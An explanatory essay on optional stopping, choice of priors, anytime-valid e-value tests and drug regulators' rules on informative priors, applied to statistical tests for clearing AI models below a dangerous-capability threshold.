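In the 1962 discussion, the American statistician Leonard Savage compared a guaranteed way to mislead people by choosing when to stop collecting data to a perpetual-motion machine, since both are impossible. He imagined an urn that holds either three red balls and one black or three black and one red. Someone who wants to convince an observer that the urn is mostly red keeps drawing balls, replacing each one, until the evidence favours red by more than ten to one. That requires drawing three more red balls than black. If the urn is mostly black, the chance of reaching that lead is 1 in 27, even with unlimited draws.

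The urn has only two possible contents, which are far apart. Savage accepted that a determined experimenter is almost sure to succeed when the truth is just on the wrong side of a boundary. He replied that the observer's prior had treated that case as very unlikely, so the observer would rarely be fooled.

By the same argument, repeated looks do not distort the conclusion of a developer whose prior matches reality. In an example with 100,000 models, the true success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, as the flat prior assumes. The developer tests each model up to 92 times and looks at the data after every attempt. It clears 1,695 models after 58 straight failures, and 82 of them have true success rates above the threshold. It clears another 678 at 92 attempts, including 34 above the threshold. Altogether, 116 of the 2,373 cleared models, or 4.9%, are above the threshold.

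Looking at the data more often can't push the share of cleared models that are above the threshold past 5%. Among models cleared with a particular record, that share equals the posterior probability, given the record, that a model is above the threshold. The rule clears a model only when this probability is below 5%, so the average across all cleared models is also below 5%.

But looking repeatedly still raises the share of cleared models that are above the threshold. If the developer had looked only once, after 92 attempts, it would have cleared 2,151 models, of which 63 (2.9%, rather than 4.9%) were above the threshold. With a single look, many models have no successes when they pass, although the rule would have allowed one. A developer that looks constantly clears each model as soon as it barely qualifies, so its error rate is close to the maximum the rule permits.

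*Impact of interim analyses on Bayesian and frequentist operating characteristics* (Massonnaud, Manns and colleagues, 2026) reports the same effect in simulated drug trials. Even when everyone agrees on the prior, a conclusion that the drug works is less informative if the investigators have looked at the data more often. The Bayesian guarantee limits this loss but doesn't prevent it.

### When real models don't match the prior

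The guarantee therefore depends on how closely the prior resembles the models that the developer actually tests. Statisticians also call Lee's fitting prior the analysis prior. They call the sampling prior, which supplies the true success rates in simulations, the design prior. *On the interplay between prior weight and variance of the robustification component* (2025) notes that the two can differ. Massonnaud and colleagues call them the investigator's and the reviewer's priors, and an investigator and a reviewer may have different interests.

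An analyst can measure the effect of a mismatch by repeating Lee's kind of simulation with several design priors and counting how many of the cleared models were above the threshold each time. The running example is simple enough to calculate exactly. In the table, the test ends after 92 attempts with the flat prior or 54 with the panel prior, because those are the points at which a model with one success can be cleared under each prior.

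| How true success rates are spread | Flat prior, one look | Flat prior, constant looks | Panel prior, one look | Panel prior, constant looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the panel prior | 0.5% | 0.8% | 2.4% | 4.9% |
| As in the flat prior | 2.9% | 4.9% | 15% | 33% |
| Evenly between 4% and 6% | 31% | 34% | 40% | 44% |

Each figure is the share of cleared models that are above the threshold. When the analysis prior matches the real spread, the share stays below 5%. When a developer uses the panel prior but the true rates follow the flat one, the share rises from 15% with one look to 33% with constant looks. With one look, every model goes through 54 attempts, which is enough to correct some of the panel's optimism, whereas most models cleared under constant looks leave after 20. Massonnaud and colleagues likewise found that disagreement between priors does more damage as the number of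 looks grows.

In the last row, about a third or more of the cleared models are on the wrong side of the threshold, whichever prior the developer uses and however often it looks, because models between 4% and 6% are hard to tell apart with so few attempts. This row may be the most realistic for later stages of testing. Developers decide whether to test further partly by how close a model seems to the threshold, so the models that reach an expensive trial are more tightly clustered around it than models overall.

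Counting errors at exactly θ = 5% is equivalent to using a design prior that puts all its weight on 5%. *Alternative prior specifications and extension to hybrid-controlled trials in Bayesian designs* (2026) proves a version of this for drug trials, where such a prior, combined with an uninformative analysis prior, reproduces the conventional error rate. Seen this way, the critics have chosen an especially demanding design prior, and the strict Bayesians have chosen a single prior for both design and analysis. Zhou and Ji recommend an approach between these two, checking a Bayesian design under a range of plausible scenarios. According to Ji, the FDA's draft guidance lets companies justify some designs this way, if the agency agrees.

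#### Whether anyone believes the prior

The Bayesian guarantee is most convincing when the prior expresses a real belief. De Heide and Grünwald (2017) propose checking this with a bet in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*. They asked several Bayesians who used a standard default prior for a coin's bias whether they would accept a gamble that the prior made favourable, and most refused. Someone who believed the flat prior in the running example should be willing to bet at odds of 19 to 1 that θ exceeds 5%. Few people would take that bet after seeing earlier models almost never manage the task.

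De Heide and Grünwald also simulated a test of whether a new fertiliser changes the height of wheat. Each simulated researcher collected data until the odds reached ten to one or the sample reached its maximum size. When the fertiliser's true effect was drawn from the prior, the calculated odds were accurate, even with early stopping. De Heide and Grünwald then fixed the true average height at 130 centimetres, compared with 100 for the old fertiliser. The odds were still roughly right at a fixed sample size, but on average they were clearly too high when researchers stopped early. A prior chosen for convenience may therefore be good enough for a test of fixed length but misleading for one that stops early.

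The Stopping Rule Principle is even less help if the prior depends on the data. Hendriksen and colleagues warn that conclusions can then depend on the stopping rule. Optstop's prior for individual questions depends on the data, so the principle doesn't fully justify how Optstop decides when to stop repeating a question. The close agreement between Optstop's shortened and full tests is better evidence that the method works, at least on the benchmarks Pilditch tried.

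Hendriksen and colleagues think that when the stakes are high, most researchers would want a limit on errors that holds whatever the truth is, not just on average over a prior. Massonnaud and colleagues add that nobody can guarantee the share of wrong conclusions to everyone, because people have different priors. A developer can promise the public that it will clear a model at the threshold no more than 5% of the time, but the public must accept its design prior before the developer can promise that only 5% of its cleared models are dangerous.

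### Keeping the error rate fixed while looking constantly

Anytime-valid methods give that kind of guarantee without limiting the number of looks. They are built on e-values, which the previous section illustrated with bettors' winnings. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) defines an e-value as a quantity that is never negative and whose average is at most 1 if the claim under test is true.

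Here the claim is that θ is at least 5%. The earlier bet against it, with 1% as the rival rate, multiplies the stake by 0.99/0.95 after a failure and by 0.01/0.05 after a success. If θ is exactly 5%, the average multiplier is

0.95 × (0.99/0.95) + 0.05 × (0.01/0.05) = 0.99 + 0.01 = 1

The game is then fair, and if θ is higher the developer loses money on average. In a game like this, the chance that the stake ever grows to 20 times its original size is at most 1 in 20. If the developer clears the model only when the stake reaches that size, the chance of a false clearance is at most 5%, even if it looks at the data after every attempt, pauses for a month, or continues long after it had planned to stop. This is Wald's test without the limit that raises an alarm.

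The price is a longer test:

| Successes so far | Attempts to clear, flat prior | Attempts to clear, betting on 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58 | 73 |
| 1 | 92 | 113 |
| 2 | 123 | 153 |
| 3 | 152 | 193 |

If θ is really 1%, the flat-prior rule takes about 85 attempts on average to clear the model, and the betting rule takes about 120, roughly 40% more.

Expert opinion can still shorten or lengthen the test, but it no longer changes the limit on errors. The developer can spread its stake over all the rates below 5%, in the proportions given by the panel prior, instead of betting everything on 1%. The model then needs 77 straight failures to be cleared. If the panel is wrong and θ is exactly 5%, the chance of a false clearance is still at most 5%, compared with at least 36% under the posterior rule. If the panel is badly wrong about which low rates are likely, the developer has to run extra attempts.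 This is much better for a release decision, because the developer that chose the panel bears most of the consequences of the panel's mistakes.

Some Bayesian calculations lack this property. Hendriksen and colleagues show that a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predicted the results, has the same 1-in-20 limit when the hypothesis under test is a single value. If that hypothesis covers a range of values, the limit may hold only on average over the prior. The bet above keeps the limit for every success rate from 5% upwards because higher rates only make the developer lose faster.

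A confidence sequence applies the same idea to estimates. The developer runs a bet against every possible success rate and discards each rate once the bet against it has grown 20-fold. The remaining rates form an interval, which the developer can recalculate after every attempt. There is at least a 95% chance that all of these intervals contain the true rate, whereas an ordinary 95% interval gives that assurance only for a single look planned in advance. The intervals have to be wider in return. After 73 straight failures, the upper limit is about 5% if the bets are designed for a true rate of 1%, compared with 4.0% for an ordinary one-sided limit.

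### Uses in AI evaluation

Researchers began applying these methods to AI in earnest in 2026. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi come closest to the running example by using Wald's test to check whether a capability is absent. *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (2026) instead uses running e-values to rank language models, and *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compares how quickly different betting methods stop on simulated results.

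*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) deals with auditors who look for groups of cases in which a system performs badly, without specifying those groups in advance, and who choose each test based on what they have already found. E-values still limit the rate of false findings. Red-teamers also follow up on whatever seems promising, so this method may be more useful for dangerous-capability evaluations than one that requires a fixed list of prompts. But a false finding here means reporting a fault that doesn't exist. A developer that wants to limit false clearances has to bet against the claim that the model is dangerous.

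Betting on each attempt separately also misleads when attempts are related. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), a test of whether AI models can read financial charts, groups related questions into episodes and places one bet on each episode. Shuffling the questions isn't enough, because those from the same episode remain related. In the earlier case of 20 failures caused by one missing tool, a developer that bet on each attempt would more than double its stake. It should instead place one bet on the whole batch, and would then need many more batches before it could clear the model.

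## Why drug regulators restrict informative priors

Drug companies have long wanted to shorten trials by using what they already know. Regulators have been reluctant to let them, because an informative prior that favours a drug makes it easier to approve one that doesn't work. The panel prior creates the same problem in the running example. The table shows how often a model is cleared at the first opportunity under each prior, which comes after 20 straight failures with the panel prior and 58 with the flat prior.

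| True success rate | Panel prior | Flat prior |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 0.2% |
| 5% | 36% | 5% |
| 1% | 82% | 56% |

The 10% and 5% rows show false clearances. The 1% row shows how the developer benefits from its panel, since a much safer model is more likely to pass quickly.

Regulators also worry because the company that profits from an approval normally proposes the prior. In *FDA Draft Guidance for the Use of Bayesian Methods in Clinical Trials*, Gelman, van Zwet and Więcek support wider use of Bayesian methods but warn that companies could introduce optimistic assumptions through a favourable prior. A developer could do this without falsifying anything. If its panel's best guess was 1.7% and the developer gave that guess the weight of 60 attempts, the prior would be Beta(1,59). The probability that θ exceeds 5% would then be 4.8%, low enough for the model to qualify for clearance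 before any testing.

The FDA describes a similar case in medicines for children. If a company gave its adult trial results full weight, those results would already meet the usual criteria for success, and would often outweigh the children's results whatever those were.

### Why a strict error limit cancels the benefit

Regulators usually limit the type I error rate, the chance that a trial of a drug with no effect ends in success. The conventional limit is 2.5%. In a capability test, the equivalent is the chance of clearing a model whose capability is exactly at the threshold. Power is the chance that a trial detects a real effect or, in a capability test, the chance of clearing a model whose capability is well below the threshold.

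Kopp‐Schneider, Calderazzo and Wiesenfarth (2019), in *Power gains by using external information in clinical trials*, showed that even good outside information typically cannot increase a trial's power if the limit on type I error is strict. The European Medicines Agency's meeting report, *Workshop on the use of Bayesian statistics in clinical development* (2025), summarises the reason. Many simple problems have a "uniformly most powerful" test, which has the highest possible power for its error rate whatever the true effect, so no prior can improve on it.

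The running example shows why regulators restrict informative priors. Suppose the developer always runs 100 attempts and then decides. It can clear a model with at most one success under the flat prior, or at most two under the panel prior. Using the panel prior raises the chance of clearing a model with a 1% success rate from 74% to 92%, but it also raises the chance of clearing a model at the threshold from 3.7% to 11.8%.

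The prior only moves the cutoff, so a developer with no panel could get the same figures by allowing two successes. If a regulator capped false clearances at 5%, the developer would have to go back to allowing one success. It could keep the panel prior only by clearing the model at a posterior probability below 2.8% instead of 5%, which would cancel the effect of the panel's opinion.

*Bayesian methods* describes a planned trial of a blood-filtering treatment for sepsis. The researchers plan to use an earlier trial as an informative prior and to declare a benefit if the probability of one exceeds 95%. They concede that if the treatment does nothing, they will have a more than 5% chance of concluding that it works. Requiring 99% instead would lower that chance, but they would lose the extra power that is their reason for using the prior.

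In another talk at the EMA workshop, speakers seemed to contradict this result by reporting that borrowing data across heart disease trials could raise power for one outcome from about 50% to about 79% without inflating false positives. That is possible if the error calculation assumes that the drug also does nothing in the trials that supply the borrowed data, because those data would then usually suggest that the drug doesn't work. A panel's opinion doesn't protect against false positives in this way, because the experts may be just as reassured when the model is dangerous.

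Kopp‐Schneider's result shows that nobody can benefit from outside information while demanding the same protection as if it might be entirely wrong. This doesn't make the information worthless, but someone has to decide that it is good enough to justify a higher error rate in cases that are unlikely given that information. The regulators differ over when they will do that.

### How the regulators' positions differ

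The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which writes common standards for drug regulators, has allowed Bayesian methods since 1998 if the reasons for using them are clear and the conclusions are robust. But companies rarely used them for the main analysis of a decisive drug trial.

Medical devices were an exception. The FDA's 2010 guidance on device trials allows looser control of type I error when the prior is credible, according to the sepsis researchers. Lee reports that device trials use earlier trials extensively, but warns that results can change substantially between generations of a device. Device reviewers may since have become more cautious. The law firm Hogan Lovells says in *FDA signals long-awaited embrace of Bayesian methods in drug and biologic trials* that some recent experience suggests they prefer Bayesian designs that a company can also justify by conventional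 error rates.

In January 2026 the FDA published draft guidance on using Bayesian methods in trials of drugs and biological products. Gelman and colleagues call it a major break with the past, because the agency no longer insists on controlling type I error when the prior is informative. The FDA said in its press release that it wanted to address high costs and long timelines. It had also promised the industry such a document in an agreement on the fees that companies pay for reviews. The draft is not binding, and the FDA invites comments on it in a plain-language summary, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2026).

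Europe is moving more slowly. Workshop participants discussed a case in which the FDA had accepted a Bayesian result and EMA had not. They also heard about a company that wanted to share control patients between parallel trials in multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. Regulators refused to accept this as the main analysis because the patients and their later treatments might differ between trials, and the risk of a false positive (type I error) would rise. The workshop report doesn't set out an official position, and EMA has yet to adopt one. EMA's *Concept Paper for the Development of a Reflection Paper* (2026) lists the open questions, including which other error rates might be acceptable when a company can't control type I error. EMA plans to publish a draft of the reflection paper in September 2027 and the final version in June 2028.

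ICH's draft guideline on adaptive trials, E20, is closer to the European position. It covers trials whose design can change after an interim look at the data, and its main requirement is still control of type I error. Companies may use informative priors, but they have to justify them, fix them in advance and simulate what happens if the priors are wrong. *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that companies objected to having to justify adaptive designs more thoroughly than ordinary ones.

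Comments on the FDA's draft mostly asked for more freedom or more detail. Al-Faruque (2026) reports in *Industry asks FDA to affirm Bayesian methods guidance applies broadly to drugs* that two American trade groups wanted the agency to state that Bayesian methods suit all drugs, not just those for children and rare diseases. One of them, BIO, also asked when the FDA would still expect companies to control type I error. The drug company EMD Serono suggested that companies that don't control this error rate should state in advance how often they expect to look at the data. This would be useful because frequent looks do the most damage when the prior is wrong.

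Statisticians disagreed about whether the FDA's draft guidance went far enough. *Implications of the Draft FDA Bayesian Guidance* (2026) praises the draft for judging designs by purely Bayesian measures. A blog post, *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), criticizes the draft because the first method it offers for setting success criteria is still calibration to type I error.

### What the FDA asks for

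A company that wants to use a Bayesian analysis must first define success, usually as a high enough probability that the drug's effect exceeds some minimum. The FDA describes three ways to choose these figures.

The company can calibrate its decision criteria to the type I error rate. The FDA considers this suitable for noninformative priors and for complicated adaptive trials that don't borrow outside data. In the running example, with a 5% limit and no successes allowed, a developer who did this would need 59 straight failures. The developer could use the panel prior, but would have to wait until the probability that θ exceeds 5% fell below about 0.67%.

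Alternatively, the company can interpret the posterior probability directly. If a drug has a 98% probability of working, the company and the agency decide whether a 2% chance that it doesn't work is small enough. The original rule in the running example works this way and clears the model after 20 failures. The FDA considers this approach appropriate only if the prior accurately reflects all the existing evidence.

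In the remaining approach, the company weighs the harm of approving a useless drug against the harm of rejecting a good one, and sets the criteria to minimise the expected loss. An AI developer using this approach would need to quantify the harm of clearing a dangerous model and the harm of delaying a safe one.

#### Evidence for the prior

A company that wants to use an informative prior has to explain why a trial without one would be impractical. It should decide which kinds of evidence to include before it searches, then look for all relevant evidence, including anything that casts doubt on the drug. It also has to list the sources it left out and say why. These rules are meant to stop a company from collecting only the studies that make its drug look good. The FDA adds that it can help if the people who decide how much weight to give old trials do so before they know those trials' results.

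An AI developer could apply the same discipline to expert panels by naming the experts, the questions and the weight of each answer before anyone gave an estimate, and by publishing the results of every panel it consulted. In the Cybench pilot, one group of experts ended near 33% and the other near 60%. A developer that commissioned both groups and reported only the first would present a badly misleading prior, even if it reported that group's discussion accurately.

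Old evidence also has to be relevant. The FDA checks whether earlier studies differed in their patients, in how researchers measured the outcome or in the other treatments available at the time, and it prefers recent data. It generally wants data on individual patients, so reviewers can check how well the groups match, and it trusts randomised comparisons more than results from a single group. The American Academy of Pediatrics asked the agency not to set a rigid cutoff for the age of data, because old results can still apply if medical practice hasn't changed. That argument is much weaker for AI, where a year-old forecast may concern models several generations behind the one under test.

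#### Sceptical and enthusiastic priors

A sceptical prior treats a large benefit as unlikely. The FDA suggests using one when several closely related drugs have failed, or when a new drug will probably be only slightly better than existing ones, though this isn't yet standard practice. In a trial with interim looks, a sceptical prior also makes it harder for a lucky start to end the trial in success. An enthusiastic prior expects some benefit, and companies can use it to keep an unlucky start from ending the trial for futility. Speakers at the EMA workshop also recommended a sceptical prior for deciding whether to stop for success and an enthusiastic one for deciding whether to stop for futility.

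The terms "sceptical" and "enthusiastic" are confusing when applied to AI. A sceptical prior about a model's dangerous abilities favours release, as an enthusiastic prior favours approval in a drug trial. The cautious prior for a release decision is therefore one that assigns a high probability to the model having the dangerous ability.

Suppose an outside reviewer expects the model to succeed about 10% of the time and gives that estimate the weight of 20 attempts. The resulting Beta(2,18) prior puts the probability that θ exceeds 5% at 75%, and it takes 74 straight failures to bring that probability below 5%. A model with a true success rate of 5% would fail all 74 attempts, and so pass the test, only 2.2% of the time. A model with a 1% success rate would pass 48% of the time, compared with 82% under the panel prior.

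#### Checking what happens if the prior is wrong

The FDA expects companies to simulate prior-data conflict when they design the trial. They should vary the drug's true effect over a wide range, including no effect, and report how often the trial reaches the wrong conclusion. The table at the start of this section does this for three success rates. After the trial, companies should repeat the analysis with other reasonable priors and show whether the conclusion changes.

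EMA's concept paper mentions a version called a tipping-point analysis, which finds how far the prior has to move before the conclusion changes. In the running example, it hardly has to move. After 20 failures, the probability that θ exceeds 5% is 4.8% under the panel prior. With Beta(1,38), which is worth one attempt fewer, the probability is 5.1% and the model can't yet be cleared. Nobody could defend 40 attempts as the right weight for the panel's opinion while rejecting 39, so a reviewer who saw this analysis would probably ask for more testing.

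#### A small role for expert opinion

The FDA lists expert consensus as a possible source for a prior, alongside data from earlier trials, laboratory work and medical records. It says formal expert elicitation, in which experts judge how well existing data apply to a new group of patients, may sometimes help companies decide how much of the older data to use. But it wants companies to consult the agency first and fix the procedure in advance.

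The DINAMO trial of two diabetes drugs in children worked roughly this way. The trial risked being too small, so the researchers added a supplementary analysis that borrowed from earlier studies, and experts helped set the weights. The trial's own result for one of the drugs, linagliptin, was not statistically significant, but the supplementary analysis gave a 98.2% probability that the drug was better than a placebo. Even experts who only set weights can therefore strongly influence the conclusion.

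In the running example, the experts do much more than this. The panel studied the model's training and its predecessors, but the developer has no earlier results that a reviewer could reanalyse. It has only the panel's estimate, which is given the weight of 40 attempts. An AI developer could come closer to the FDA's approach by starting with recorded attempts from earlier models and asking the experts only how many of them should count.

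### The approval of Rebyota

Rebyota shows how an informative prior can help a drug win approval. It is a single rectal dose of bacteria from screened donors' stool, given to prevent repeated infections with *Clostridioides difficile*, which causes severe diarrhoea. The company had trouble recruiting patients for its final trial. According to *A Comparison of Currently Available and Investigational Fecal Microbiota Transplant Products*, the FDA recommended borrowing data from an earlier placebo-controlled trial with a similar design.

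The final trial gave Rebyota to 180 people and a placebo to 87. Treatment succeeded if a patient's diarrhoea from the infection did not return within eight weeks. The company's criterion was a probability of at least 97.5% that Rebyota was better than the placebo.

| | Rebyota | Placebo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final trial alone | 71% | 62% | 9 points |
| With the earlier trial included | 70.4% | 58.1% | 12.3 points |

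The figures for the final trial alone come from *Controversies in the Prevention and Treatment of Clostridioides difficile Infection in Adults*, which also gives a 95% interval of 1.4 to 23.3 points for the combined difference. In the combined analysis, the probability that Rebyota was better was 98.6%. The FDA approved the product in 2022.

A rough calculation using flat priors and only the final trial's results gives a probability of about 92%, which would have missed the target. The analysis therefore met the target only because it included the earlier trial. Including that trial helped mostly by lowering the placebo group's estimated success rate by about four points, and it barely changed the estimate for Rebyota.

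The prior was unusually easy to defend because it came from a randomised trial of the same product in similar patients, and the FDA had agreed to its use. But a company usually starts a final trial only because an earlier one looked promising, so the results available for borrowing are more likely than average to be lucky. Duke-Margolis (2026), a health policy institute that commented on the FDA's draft, notes that it can be hard to decide how much to reduce the weight of pilot data when they disagree with the final trial.

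For an AI developer, the closest equivalent to Rebyota's earlier trial might be tests of an earlier snapshot of the same model, run with the same tools on the same task. Results from the previous model are more like Lee's example of a device that has changed between generations. The panel's opinion is even less comparable to Rebyota's earlier trial.

### What changes when the product is an AI model

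A drug company has to show that its product has an effect, while an AI developer that wants to clear a model has to show that a dangerous ability is absent, or at least rare enough to fall below the threshold. Both want to establish the conclusion that lets them sell their product, so regulators' suspicion of enthusiastic priors also applies to an AI developer's reassuring priors.

ICH recommends that futility rules in drug trials usually be nonbinding, so a company can continue a trial after discouraging interim results. Continuing doesn't make a false approval more likely. But in a capability test, stopping for futility clears the model. A developer should be free to keep testing after its rule permits clearance, but it should never clear a model before then. ICH also notes that a drug trial usually needs a minimum size, because one that ends very early provides little evidence about safety,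 whatever it shows about benefit. A minimum number of real attempts would likewise keep a panel's confident prior from replacing most of a capability test.

Drug regulators mainly allow borrowing where a full trial would be difficult, such as in rare diseases. Participants at the EMA workshop disagreed about whether borrowing should be allowed only when necessary. That condition would be sensible for AI, because it would rule out reassuring priors in automated tests, where a developer can easily run more attempts instead, but allow them in human uplift trials.

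The largest difference between drug companies and AI developers is that drug companies have to persuade a regulator. If the FDA rejects the prior, the company has to run a bigger trial or try a different analysis, and the drug stays off the market in the meantime. AI developers mostly set their own thresholds, choose their own experts and decide whether the results are good enough. A developer could follow all of the FDA's advice about documents and simulations and still have no reviewer with the power to reject its analysis.

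A prior that treats a dangerous capability as likely needs less supervision, because if it overstates the danger, the developer pays for much of the unnecessary testing and protection. Rules for AI could therefore set strict conditions for priors that make clearance easier and few for those that make it harder.

### The cost of refusing every prior

A regulator that ignored all earlier evidence would also do harm. Companies would have to run larger trials, patients would wait longer for drugs that work, and more trial participants would receive a placebo or an inferior treatment. Extra attempts in a capability test likewise delay the release of safe models and take up specialists' time.

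The FDA also argues that inflation of the type I error rate is a poor measure of how strongly a prior influences a trial. That rate is calculated assuming the drug has no effect, while the prior contains evidence that it does. In the running example, the 36% figure applies to a model exactly at the threshold, which the panel considers unlikely.

Participants at the EMA workshop discussed an alternative that takes this into account, which is to average the error over the range of plausible effects. If an analyst averages over all the dangerous success rates, weighting each as the panel does, the chance of a false clearance is 24% after 20 failures and 2% after the flat prior's 58. Averaging therefore makes the panel prior look somewhat better, but a test that passes almost a quarter of dangerous models is hard to defend even on the panel's own assumptions.

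The flat prior's starting probability of 95% that the model is above the threshold is itself a strong claim. It also depends on which quantity the analyst gives a flat prior, a problem that both the FDA and EMA mention. Suppose the developer cares about an attacker who can make 20 attempts, and treats every chance of at least one success, from 0% to 100%, as equally likely. This sounds just as neutral, but it is equivalent to a Beta(1,20) prior on θ. The probability that θ exceeds 5% is then 36% instead of 95%, and the model needs 39 straight failures for clearance instead of 58, even though neither prior contains any evidence about the model.

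Conventional tests also depend on prior beliefs. Ji points out that their designers use earlier studies and clinical judgement to choose the size of a trial, so their beliefs affect the results without appearing in the analysis. Gelman and colleagues point out that regulators already rely on informal judgement, citing a survey of 912 FDA applications. The survey found that the agency didn't consistently cite its earlier reasoning and sometimes approved a drug on a later review by reinterpreting the same evidence.

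The best argument for allowing formal priors in AI testing is that Anthropic and METR already rely on what they know about earlier models, and a ban would leave that influence in place without showing how large it is. If a developer wrote down a Beta(1,39) prior, which carries as much weight as 40 attempts, a critic could object that 40 is too many. It is much harder to argue with a statement that a model is probably below the threshold.

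### Who should choose the prior

Gelman and colleagues propose that the analyst should state the prior clearly and that readers should be able to judge its influence on the result. An AI developer could meet both requirements by publishing the prior's two parameters and the number of attempts and successes. Anyone could then recalculate the result with a different prior. In dangerous areas the developer may need to keep the tasks secret, but publishing the counts would usually reveal very little about them.

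Even with openness, a developer could act on its own prior while its critics recalculated. An outside body, such as a government institute or an independent evaluator, could choose the prior instead. It would have less to gain from a release, but it would depend on the developer for much of its information, as METR does. It might also be too cautious, since people would blame it for a disaster but rarely notice a useful model it had delayed.

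Another possibility is to require that a model pass under several priors fixed in advance, so that nobody has the final choice. The developer could contribute its panel prior and an outside reviewer a sceptical one, such as the Beta(2,18) described earlier. After 74 straight failures, the probability that θ exceeds 5% is 0.3% under the panel prior, 2.1% under the flat prior and just under 5% under the reviewer's. The model then passes under all three, so the developer can settle the disagreement by running 54 more attempts than its panel prior required.

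The reviewer's prior would also need supporting evidence and a limit on its weight, because an extreme enough prior could block any model indefinitely. In a trial with human volunteers, the developer may be unable to afford the extra observations. The developer would then have to persuade the reviewer that the panel's evidence was good enough, or release the model with the safeguards it would need if the reviewer were right.

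## Priors that lose weight when the data disagree

The panel prior keeps its full weight however badly it fits the results, so it could outweigh even four successes in four attempts. Statisticians have many ways to reduce the weight of outside information, which they call discounting, and drug regulators often want companies to use one. Some methods reduce the weight by the same amount regardless of the new data, while others reduce it more when the information fits the new data poorly. These methods protect a developer less well against a wrongly reassuring panel than against some other mistakes.

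Many of these methods respond to prior-data conflict, which means results that would be surprising if the prior were right. An analyst can calculate the probability of each result under the prior before the test begins. Under the panel prior, a model that makes 20 attempts has a 66% chance of no successes, a 23% chance of one and an 8% chance of two. The chance of three or more is only 3.5%, so three successes would be a good reason to doubt the panel. But 20 failures are the most likely result under the prior, so they can't count as a conflict, even though a model exactly at the threshold would fail all 20 attempts 36% of the time.

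### A fixed discount

The simplest method is the power prior, which raises the probability of the old results to a power a₀ between 0 and 1:

prior(θ) ∝ (probability of the old results given θ)^a₀ × initial prior(θ)

The weight a₀ ranges from 0, which ignores the old results, to 1, which counts them in full, so n₀ old observations are worth about a₀ × n₀ new ones. *From priors to performance* (Chen, Santos and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on borrowing old data, uses a₀ = 0.5 for an earlier melanoma trial, so its 262 patients count as roughly 131.

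Setting a₀ to 0.5 halves the panel prior's 38 imaginary failures to 19 and gives Beta(1,20). The model must then fail 39 times in a row to be cleared, instead of 20, and the chance that a model exactly at the threshold does so falls from 36% to 13.5%.

The weak point is that someone has to choose a₀, and the choice stays fixed whatever the results. The 19 imaginary failures remain in the calculation even if the model succeeds every time.

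A variant called the normalised power prior treats a₀ as unknown and estimates it from the new results. Its formula needs an extra scaling term, without which a supposedly neutral prior on a₀ can favour some discounts over others. If every a₀ from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start, the model in the running example needs 37 failures to be cleared. By then the average a₀ has risen from 0.5 to about 0.62, because each failure makes the panel look more trustworthy. Estimating the discount therefore makes clearance slightly easier than fixing it at one half.

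### Mixing the panel prior with a flat one

A mixture prior gives the panel's opinion a probability w of being applicable and spreads the rest over a much vaguer prior:

prior(θ) = w × Beta(1,39) + (1−w) × Beta(1,1)

After the test, each part updates in the usual way, and the weight between them changes too. If m₁ is the probability of the results under the panel prior and m₀ is their probability under the flat prior, the panel's new weight is

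w′ = w × m₁ / [w × m₁ + (1−w) × m₀]

*Including historical control data in simultaneous inference for pre-clinical multi-arm studies* (2026) describes the starting weight of the vague part as the analyst's scepticism about the old information.

The best-known version in drug trials is the robust meta-analytic-predictive prior, which Schmidli and colleagues proposed in 2014. Analysts first combine several earlier trials in a statistical model that allows for differences between them, and use the model to predict the success rate in a new trial. They then add a vague part to that prediction in case the new trial is unlike the others.

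*On fixed and uncertain mixture prior weights* (2023) gives an example from a trial of the antibody secukinumab. Eight earlier trials with a total of 179 placebo patients produced a Beta(11,32) prior for the placebo response rate, which carries as much information as only 43 patients. In the new trial, one of six placebo patients responded, in line with the earlier trials. If four of the six had responded, the old prior alone would have given an average response rate of 31%, compared with the observed 67%. In a mixture with equal starting weights, the old prior's weight would have fallen to 23% and the average would have been 55%.

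#### The running example

Suppose the developer gives the panel prior a weight of 80% and the flat prior 20%. The table shows the results after 20 attempts. The last four columns give the probability that θ exceeds 5%. "Halved panel" is the power prior Beta(1,20).

| Successes in 20 | Panel's weight in the mixture | Panel alone | Mixture | Halved panel | Flat prior alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
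| 0 | 98% | 4.8% | 5.4% | 12.9% | 34.1% |
| 1 | 95% | 19.9% | 22.5% | 39.9% | 71.7% |
| 2 | 86% | 42.9% | 49.5% | 67.7% | 91.5% |
| 3 | 67% | 65.9% | 76.4% | 86.2% | 98.1% |
| 5 | 16% | 92.6% | 98.8% | 98.6% | Over 99.9% |

After three successes, the panel's weight falls from 80% to 67%, and the probability that θ exceeds the threshold is 76%. After five, the panel has little effect on the result. The mixture also resolves the problem of the model that succeeds on its first four attempts. In that case, the panel's weight drops to about 0.02%, and the probability that θ exceeds 5% is over 99.99%.

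When the model fails every time, the mixture barely helps. Twenty failures raise the panel's weight to 98%, and the probability that θ exceeds 5% is 5.4%. Although the developer has allowed a 20% chance that the panel's opinion is irrelevant, the model can be cleared after 22 failures instead of 20. A model exactly at the threshold would still pass 32% of the time.

The panel's prior gains weight even after two successes in 20 attempts, although a 10% success rate is double the threshold. The mixture compares the panel's prior only with the flat prior, which puts half of its probability on success rates above 50%. A model that good would almost never fail 18 times in 20. The worrying possibility is a success rate of perhaps 5% to 10%, but the flat prior gives that range only a twentieth of its probability. A run of failures quickly rules out the very high rates, so the flat prior loses weight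 and the mixture stops reflecting the developer's doubt about the panel.

Changing the weights doesn't help much. With equal weights, the model needs 26 failures to pass. The panel's starting weight has to fall to about 10% before the mixture requires 40 failures, roughly as many as the halved panel prior. Replacing the flat prior with the outside reviewer's more pessimistic one, Beta(2,18), doesn't help much either. With 80% on the panel and 20% on the reviewer, the model needs 28 failures. Requiring it to pass under each prior separately would take 74, because a mixture shifts weight toward the more reassuring prior as soon as the model starts failing, while separate tests apply the reviewer's prior in full.

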